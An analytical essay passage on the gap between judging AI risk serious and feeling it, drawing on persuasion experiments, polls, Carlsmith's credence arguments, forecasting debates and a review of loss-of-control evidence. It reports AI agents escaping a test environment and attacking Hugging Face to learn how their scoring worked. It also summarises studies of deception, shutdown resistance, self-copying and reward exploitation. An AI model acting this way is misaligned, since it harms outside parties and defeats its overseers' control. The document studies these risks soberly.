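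The closest example is an informal test reported in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*. In it, 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the American president as advisers rushed in to announce a Chinese breakthrough in AI. With 21 people in each group, an effect must be nearly 0.9 standard deviations for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and none of the As-If Machine's effects on attitudes were that large. The questions were also about cooperation rather than how dangerous AI felt.

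Putting an early date on a scenario may do little by itself. UC Merced reports that in March 2024, researchers told three groups of Americans that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The groups given the earlier dates were not significantly more alarmed than the group given 2060, although construal-level theory predicts that they would be. People may not have believed the dates, or they may have thought their own jobs were safe whenever the AI arrived. Either reaction would also make a scenario about extinction less alarming.

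In a tabletop exercise, people make decisions inside a scenario. Intelligence Rising, developed by researchers with links to Oxford and Cambridge, assigns players to governments and AI companies. They choose what to build and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences. A player who races ahead because she distrusts a rival experiences the pressure that many researchers cite as their reason for continuing to build AI. In 2024 some of the developers described lessons from 43 games, based on the facilitators' experience. Facilitators can report what players did and how they talked about it afterwards. Finding out whether the game changed them would require comparing them with similar people who had spent the day at an ordinary seminar, preferably after a few months. The people who sign up for such games are also probably more interested in AI risk than their colleagues.

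### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real accident is an unplanned test of how people react. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. A programming assistant that edits its tests has a similar aim, but these agents attacked another company to achieve it.

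The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk on liberal and conservative focus groups that summer. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the script fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in and observed what it calls a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

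Engagious gives no figures for the effect and had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the break-in may not account for the whole effect. Its other main finding is easier to trust because it came from the first round alone. Participants supported all six proposed policies, such as government tests of AI systems, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to make people feel the danger to win support for those policies.

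Polls might show whether the break-in affected the country as a whole, but no published comparison isolates its effect. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that finished in early June, before the break-in. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) reports a mid-September Politico poll in which 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk. The pollsters asked different questions, and "a significant risk" can be much less than "likely", so the two polls do not establish a rise from 27% to 37%.

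A Reuters/Ipsos poll did ask the same question twice. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents saw AI's effect on society as negative in September, up from 36% in August. The August poll came after the break-in, so it can't serve as a baseline. With about 1,300 people in each poll, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the difference were nearly four points or more. Jacob Coxon's resignation and AI companies' calls for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed, also came in September.

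Comparisons over longer periods suggest that politics affects concern about AI more than the break-in did. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this possibility rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence barely changed. If the break-in had frightened everyone who heard of it, both parties should have moved in the same direction. Concern about extinction had also risen between two polls in 2025, before the break-in (YouGov, 2025).

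Few people may have known enough about the break-in to react. If a fifth of adults had heard of it, and a tenth of those became newly worried about extinction, the share of all adults worried about extinction would rise by two percentage points, which is too small a change for an ordinary poll to distinguish from chance.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better baseline. The Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and another 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The second survey ended the day before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible for the break-in. Repeating the questions would show how much opinion had changed since then. To separate the effect of the break-in from that of September's news, the Center would also have to ask people which events they had heard about and when.

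LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes an Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults said that warnings about AI had led them to use it less or stop. Most of that group said they had only cut down. The answers were self-reported, and the question was about warnings rather than the break-in.

### When nothing terrible happens

A near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but didn't because of luck, can make people less cautious. In an experiment that the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, people evaluated the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, a fault he had neglected appeared, but a lucky alignment of the spacecraft with the sun saved the mission. People rated the manager about as highly after the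 near miss as after the trouble-free success, although the fault had shown that his decisions were dangerous.

Knowing about a hazard does not seem to protect people from this mistake. In 2011 Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin reported that people who read about a past lucky escape, including those with a special interest in risk and natural disasters, were less willing to buy flood insurance. In 2012 the three researchers found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

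The break-in can be interpreted both ways. The programmer who blogs as antirez calls it "a joke" but tells readers to look at how it happened rather than how it ended. He expects the first serious AI accident to begin the same way, inside a company testing a new model. Someone who remembers only that Hugging Face survived may conclude that escaped agents are a nuisance. AI researchers could be more likely than the public to make this mistake, because they hear about many more incidents that end harmlessly.

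But calling the break-in a near miss assumes that something much worse could easily have happened. The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that for hacking but not for extinction. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that OpenAI took a common technology, removed its restrictions and released it with poor containment, like putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one would not crash. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" because he thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. He still considers the break-in negligent and wants governments to intervene.

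Made-up numbers can illustrate Newport's disagreement with people who found the break-in much more ominous. Suppose a woman thinks that a catastrophe requires developers to lose control of their agents, which she considers 50% likely. If they do, she thinks there is a 10% chance of AI powerful and hostile enough to kill everyone. She therefore puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If the break-in convinces her that loss of control is 90% likely, her estimate rises to 9%. Someone who agrees with Newport might put the second probability at 0.1%. The same change would raise his estimate from 0.05% to 0.09%, and he would have no reason to be frightened for humanity. Their disagreement is about how capable future systems will be, so they can agree about everything that happened at Hugging Face.

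One of Newport's readers objects that AI has improved too fast in 2026 for anyone to be confident that superintelligence is many breakthroughs away. That objection concerns the second probability, and the break-in provides much less evidence about it than about the first. The public also seems to distinguish the two dangers. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an October poll in which 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The poll had no earlier round, so many of them may already have held these views before July.

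### The costs of feeling it

Feeling the danger can harm the person who feels it. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student named Nathan describes what happened when he began to feel what he already believed about AI risk and his own mortality. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, postponed exams and ran his student group poorly. He was already good at acting on beliefs he did not feel, so he gained little from feeling them. Fear also made him care less about helping others and more about saving himself.

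Nathan's experience suggests that fear of a danger does not necessarily make people think about it more accurately. He examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thought his opinions on AI safety improved somewhat. But he became worse at deciding which problems mattered most, and he judged that overall he had become worse at forming true beliefs. He warns against generalising from his case because he has a history of obsessive rumination and had other troubles at the time. Carlsmith, whose essay had prompted the post, replied that whether a feeling fits the facts and whether it is useful are separate questions.

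Others in the discussion knew people who had been harmed by pessimism about AI, but nobody has established how common this is. A researcher who becomes frightened might work harder for some months and then burn out. A trial that measured her motivation on the afternoon she was frightened would record only the initial increase. The experiments in The As-If Machine would have missed this kind of harm, although participants did get warnings about serious medical content. A test on AI risk would need more care, especially with people who can't do much about the danger.

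Vividness can also mislead people, because false scenarios can be vivid too. Ashkinaze and colleagues show how to set up their machine for a day on which gravity stops working, and it could presumably make that event feel closer too. They warn that someone could use the machine to make an invented threat feel personal to a chosen audience. Having people write the story themselves offers some protection, but whoever runs the machine still controls the scenario and how strongly the software steers towards it. In the experiments, the machine had its largest effects on people who knew little about the topic, who would also be the least able to spot an invented threat.

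Even an honest scenario becomes less probable as its author adds detail, though the detail may make it easier to picture. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who has vividly imagined one route to catastrophe may fear that route too much and feel nothing about the others. The 14-month wait in the science funding experiment had a related drawback. It was among the details people most often praised for making the problem real, but also among those they most often found unbelievable.

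Some risks also make much better stories than others. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, quotes a scholar who admired the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence but doubted that the greatest risk was necessarily the one that was easiest to tell stories about. It also reports a wider complaint among interviewees that films and science fiction distract the public from what AI can do now. A rogue machine gives a story a motive and a moment of attack, but there might be no single climactic day if people handed over decisions to AI systems one by one until they could no longer take them back.

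The satellite experiment gives some reason to think that personal stories can help with such undramatic risks. Few participants had thought about how much of an ordinary evening depends on satellites. About a third of the favourable comments on the exercise were about discovering this dependence, and many of those mentioned card and phone payments. One participant had not believed that they depended on satellites until they tried to write about a night out.

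## Which judgement should give way

A person who judges AI to be dangerous but feels calm can remove the mismatch by becoming more afraid or by lowering her estimate of the danger. Campaigners who try to make the danger vivid assume that she should become more afraid. But her calm could also be a sign that her reasoning has gone wrong, in which case a vivid story would make her feelings mistaken too.

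### What consistency requires

Carlsmith argues that people who can foresee being frightened by a future AI should worry about it already. In his example, which dates from 2023, a person is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her credence today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

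She may give a much lower number if she doesn't imagine meeting the model. Asked about catastrophe in general, she might notice that she feels little alarm and say 10%. Or she might consider the two cases separately but imagine the model only vaguely, and say 20% if it is scary smart and 10% if it isn't. That gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 18%. When the model arrives and is as clever as she expected, she jumps to 50%.

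Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with a bet. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 18% holds a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens, and she agrees to sell it for $30 if the model turns out to be scary smart. She thinks the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, so she expects to gain $10. But when the model does turn out to be scary smart, she values the ticket at $50 and has to sell it for $30. One reader objected that people can refuse strange bets, and Carlsmith admits that a bet on the end of the world would be hard to settle. But people can make the same mistake without betting. For example, a researcher makes it if she turns down safety work at 18% and wishes she had taken it at 50%, having learned only what she already expected to learn.

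Carlsmith criticizes his own 2021 estimate on these grounds. He had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the kind of advanced AI he was worried about by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. He was predicting that if he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

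The calculation shows that a person's estimates are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Someone who puts the risk at 18% and foresees jumping to 50% could raise today's estimate to 42%, or she could decide that 50% would be an overreaction and resolve not to jump. Carlsmith's argument supports more worry now only if the estimate she would make later, when more frightened, is the better one.

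### Predictable worry

Nobody should see more than a 1/x chance of her credence ever rising x-fold, and this rule matters most for people who are nearly certain. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, though he also doubts that such estimates make sense. Someone who holds that number should see at most one chance in 50,000 of ever reaching 1%. If she also thinks the next model will more likely than not be impressive, her estimate should stay below 0.00004% when it is. The rule also applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%, because that would multiply her credence in survival by 100.

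The rule limits how much a person can expect her credence to rise on average, but she can still predict that it will probably rise. Suppose she is about to read an election result in a newspaper and is 99% sure that a particular candidate has won. Her credence has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling by 99, so the average change is zero.

In the newspaper example, she will probably become more confident in what she already believes. Likewise, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become calmer as reassuring evidence comes in. If she secretly expects to become more worried, Carlsmith thinks she should ask herself why.

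Katja Grace gave an example of an innocent reason to expect to become more worried. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, she will see a sign saying so after the first mile. If there is one, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is therefore 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%. If she does see the sign, her estimate will fall to zero. So she can predict that she will probably become more worried, even though she thinks she will probably survive.

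Someone might similarly think that AGI is likely within a few decades and would carry a small risk of catastrophe. Each year of continued progress is like another stretch of river without a sign, so her worry should rise gradually, and only modestly. The missing sign can't justify the woman in the boat jumping from 8% to 50%. If she does, either she has learned something else about the waterfall or she never accepted her own figures.

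The example also depends on her being unable to hear how big the waterfall is until she reaches it. Carlsmith accepts that some dangers from AI might give as little warning, but he objects to people who exploit this. In 2018 he overheard someone say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. A person who reasons like that can only become more worried, whatever happens.

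### Whether later fear deserves trust

Carlsmith gives a counterexample to his own premise. Someone with a phobia of flying knows a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate today to match, because she expects the later estimate to be wrong. The rule that today's estimate should equal the average of her possible later estimates applies only if she expects those to be reasonable responses to evidence.

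The nervous flyer can check her fear against the record of millions of flights. Nobody has a comparable record for AI more capable than people, so it is harder to tell whether fear of such a system would be a phobia or an accurate reaction. Carlsmith calls this a judgement call. He tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, and he thinks being close to something can help a person grasp what it means. For example, he would trust a soldier on the ground more than a journalist to know what a casualty is, even if the journalist had the correct number of casualties.

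The soldier is a poor example for Carlsmith's purpose. He understands how terrible a death in battle is, but the journalist is better placed to estimate how many soldiers will die next month. Similarly, someone who meets a very capable AI could learn how awful it would be to lose control of it without learning how likely that is. That would justify stronger feelings, but not raising the probability from 18% to 50%.

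She can test an imagined fright by asking what would cause it. If she expects to see a model hide its mistakes from the people checking it, and thinks this would be evidence of danger, she should take it into account now. If she expects only a human-sounding voice and a cold feeling in her stomach, she has no reason to change her estimate. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that his future self gives him no information and that his present self is imagining the whole reaction. But imagining a reaction can still remind a person of knowledge she has failed to use, as Carlsmith thinks he did.

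Carlsmith says the same principle should apply to reassurance. If he met a powerful AI and found it less frightening than he expected, he would treat that as evidence that he worries too much now.

### Reasons to side with the calm

In a 2023 essay, the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he was uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He considered the risk important but suspected that something was going wrong when people treated catastrophe as almost certain.

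One of his reasons was that the known arguments were a biased selection. A small group of clever people had spent years looking for reasons to expect a catastrophe, and he knew of no group that had worked as hard on reasons not to. Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side, but people have found ten of those for catastrophe and only two of those against. A newcomer who hears these twelve may think the evidence favours catastrophe, when people have just searched harder for arguments on that side. But companies that sell AI have an interest in finding reassuring arguments, so the bias could sometimes favour those instead.

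Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. Words such as "goal" and "agent" can change meaning slightly between steps, so that each step looks sound but the conclusion doesn't follow. Small doubts also accumulate. If vague wording hides doubts that should cut the chance of each of six steps from 80% to 60%, the conclusion's chance falls from 26% to less than 5%. But a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and leaving out the other ways it could happen.

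Flaws in the arguments for AI danger are reasons to lower an estimate of the danger, and a person can do that whatever she feels. They don't show that she is calm because she noticed the flaws. A researcher may be calm because a file of weights looks like a spreadsheet, which is unrelated to whether the word "goal" changes meaning partway through an argument.

Scott Alexander offers a reason to resist an argument even when nobody can find anything wrong with it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019), he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary disasters. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals. This stopped only when he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted Velikovsky and one another. He concluded that he was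 gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

If false arguments in a field sound just as convincing as true ones, then a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anybody's mind. Alexander would tell its author that it makes complete sense and keep his earlier belief. He thinks most people are right to do this most of the time, since otherwise any swindler could talk them into anything.

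Alexander applies the policy to himself only for notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. An engineer knows a lot about neural networks but may know little about how societies would respond to machines more capable than people. She could test herself as he did, by reading the best cases for several incompatible conclusions: that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, that it will remain an obedient tool, and that progress is about to stall. If each case persuades her until she reads the next, she has learned that finding an argument persuasive is weak evidence that it is true in this field.

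One of Alexander's readers, a law student, described a case where stubbornness seems to have worked. While researching the history of compulsory sterilization in the United States, the student found that nearly everyone involved had convincing arguments for it. When the Supreme Court upheld the practice in Buck v. Bell in 1927, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student thought Butler was wrong about everything else and may just have been lucky. Cases like this are easy to find in hindsight, because people remember the unexplained objections that turned out to be right.

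Alexander also sees a drawback to his advice. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but only they can discover that something everybody believes is false. The advice is also hard to apply to AI. He advises people to keep the credence they had before they heard the argument, and it is unclear what that should be for a technology that has never existed. Someone who starts from the fact that human life usually goes on as normal will have a far lower initial credence in AI danger than someone who starts from what humans have done to less intelligent animals.

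A more personal objection is that some people's alarm comes from private distress. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, someone who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011 speculates that many of its members carry pain from early childhood that makes the whole world seem terrifying. When such people meet, the essay suggests, they confirm one another's horror. This feels a little like being comforted but never comforts them, so their talk grows more desperate. The writer isn't sure that any of this is happening and thinks there is probably a real danger from AI as well.

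The essay proposes that if the world in January 2028 feels much as it did in mid-2025, while the warnings have only grown more dire, the community should consider that its main problem might be emotional. One reader replied that most people he knows who expect AGI fairly soon think it will come between 2032 and 2037, and that few of them expect anything terrible by 2028. A quiet 2028 would therefore be roughly what both sides predict, so it would be poor evidence for either.

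Distress can explain why someone believes an argument, but it can't show that the argument is false. Likewise, explanations for calm, such as Bengio's attachment to his life's work, can't show that the calm is mistaken. A better test than waiting for 2028 would be to measure how anxious students are before they first hear about AI risk and see whether this predicts their estimates of the danger a year later. Even a strong link wouldn't show whether the anxious students were overestimating the danger or the relaxed ones were underestimating it.

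### Where intuition has earned trust

The psychologist Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose quick judgements were excellent, while Daniel Kahneman had largely studied experts who judged badly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they expected to disagree about when to trust intuition but mostly didn't. They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

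Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

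As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he knew each one and could predict their performance. Figures from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure of them. Kahneman and Klein therefore warn that confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy.

An AI engineer gets quick feedback on many things, such as whether a change to the code makes a model worse, so her colleagues would be wise to check a training run she has a bad feeling about. But she has never had feedback on whether an AI more capable than people would escape control, and another ten years of working with today's models wouldn't give her any. So neither her calm about catastrophe nor another engineer's dread of it is a skilled intuition like the nurses', however skilled both engineers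 are at their jobs.

Long-range arguments don't meet the standard any better. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasts close to impossible, and a forecast about AI in 2070 is at least as hard. Intelligence doesn't make up for this difficulty. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler distinguish intelligence, the ability to reason, from expertise, which people acquire from experience with immediate and accurate feedback. The people who argue about AI catastrophe may be very intelligent, but nobody has that kind of experience of it.

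An argument has one advantage over a feeling because other people can inspect it. They can object to a vague word or test one of the steps with an experiment. The nurses' intuitions became open to the same scrutiny once researchers had worked out which signs the nurses were using. A calm researcher could examine her own intuition by asking what makes the danger seem unreal. She might answer that the argument assumes AI systems will cooperate with one another, and that she sees no reason why they would. That objection may justify a lower estimate of the danger, but she should not change her estimate if she can say only that the model is made of numbers.

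Another way to choose between worried and unworried people would be to see who has made better predictions so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 169 experts and superforecasters who in 2022 predicted the answers to 172 questions about threats to humanity. The answers to 38 of those questions are now known, and people who did well on them were neither more nor less worried about existential risks than people who did badly.

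Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The experts, who were also more worried about AI, were therefore the better forecasters here. But they overestimated green technology by more than the superforecasters did. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have been more accurate about AI partly because they expect every technology to advance quickly.

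In another result, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. This gives little support to a gut expectation that life will go on as normal. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, where such a rule does best. The rule would also have correctly predicted no extinction in every year so far, as it would in any year before an extinction.

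If neither feelings nor arguments have a good record here, a figure such as 42% may be too precise. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance rather than chance. It compares the problem to a die on which one face certainly has a star, two certainly don't, and three are unknown. The probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single number would hide how little anyone knows about the die.

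The person in Carlsmith's example could treat her own numbers like this. Perhaps she can say only that the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 80% if the model is scary smart, and between 0% and 20% if it isn't. Her overall range is then 4% to 68%. Carlsmith's 42% and 18% both lie inside it, so the jump from one to the other no longer looks like a clear mistake. Giving the range is more honest but less useful, since she still has to decide whether to spend her career on the problem.

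### Eight weeks of argument

People with opposite intuitions might settle the matter by arguing for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in the spring of 2023 and published the results in 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes the project in the journal Risk Analysis. The organizers recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement.

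| | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |

The worried group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times theirs at the end. The sceptics' arguments explained little of this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

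Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The disagreement also wasn't mainly about the next few years. The organizers asked both groups for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI with dangerous abilities to act on its own, such as avoiding attempts to shut it down. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would on average bring them only about 1.2 points closer.

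The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, including by causing a great loss of population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics thought AI could do severe harm eventually, but doubted that it could become so powerful, turn against people and kill them all by 2100.

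This came from a difference in starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics shared Sempere's doubts about such arguments.

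The participants were stating probabilities rather than feelings, and they disagreed with one another. But a researcher who gives 20% and feels as if the answer were 0.1% may be drawn to both of their starting points. If so, her calm reflects an assumption that careful forecasters defend, not just a failure of imagination. Judging by the debate, going over the same arguments again probably won't resolve her conflict.

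The study was small, and its organizers chose participants who disagreed strongly and may be unusually hard to persuade. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and the funder's staff suggested some of the worried experts. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, which suggests that more than argument was involved. That could be sensible, since trusted colleagues may have noticed something important, or it could be the kind of deference that kept students sitting in a room full of smoke.

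Some of the sceptics thought the dispute mattered less than it seemed to. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. This is true only of precautions with small downsides. Suppose a delay in AI development would halve the risk of everyone dying, but would also cause deaths by postponing new medicines. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save 4.8 million lives on average if the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimate, and 800 million if it is 20%, as the worried group estimates. Both groups should therefore accept a delay that causes one million deaths, but only the worried group should accept one that causes 50 million.

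A researcher who judges AI danger to be serious but feels calm about it can support any precaution that would be worthwhile even if her calm were justified. She has to choose between her feeling and her estimate only for more demanding precautions, which may not be worthwhile unless the danger is serious.

### Weak evidence and low risk

Experiments on AI systems might be a better way to decide than argument. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as deceiving people strategically, resisting shutdown and copying itself to other computers. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold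 outside the laboratory.

Some studies covered several properties, which made 25 assessments in all. The evidence pointed towards the property in 20 of them and away from it in five. But most of the studies had serious weaknesses, and none earned the top rating for how well its results would hold in the real world. For example, in many experiments on deception, researchers told the model to pursue some goal at all costs or strongly nudged it to do so, so the results don't show whether a model would deceive people without such prompting.

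| Property | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Awareness of its own situation | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Acting as an independent agent | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 2 | Speculative, because the studies conflict |
| Exploiting flaws in how it is scored | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
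| Persuading people | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Learning a different goal from the intended one | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that the evidence on the whole points towards danger but is of poor quality. A calm reader could easily take the phrase to mean "unlikely", but they say that it isn't a probability and that weak evidence doesn't indicate a low risk. They also looked only at systems available by mid-2025, so they didn't cover Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognized that it was in a staged test, or the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

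For the most dangerous abilities, good evidence may be impossible to obtain responsibly. The most realistic test of whether an AI could copy itself across the internet and evade every attempt to stop it would be to let it try. Researchers won't do that whether or not the AI could succeed, so the lack of such evidence is little reason to think a system is safe.

The review doesn't support very high estimates either. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% must be relying mostly on theory and starting assumptions, because these experiments can't justify the figure. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than negative ones, so the full body of evidence may be weaker still. Two of the researchers, including Uuk, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, so they had no obvious motive to play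 the evidence down.

The verdicts also depend on how strictly the raters score the studies. More generous scoring would change the verdict on an AI's awareness of its own situation from "weakly implausible" to "weakly plausible", and stricter scoring would change it to "highly implausible". A researcher who wanted the review to confirm her calm or her alarm could find a way of scoring the studies that moved the verdict in her direction.

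Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic tests, independent evaluators and a system for reporting incidents after companies release their models. They add that incident reports have a limit, because people might not notice if an AI escaped control, or might not be able to recover.
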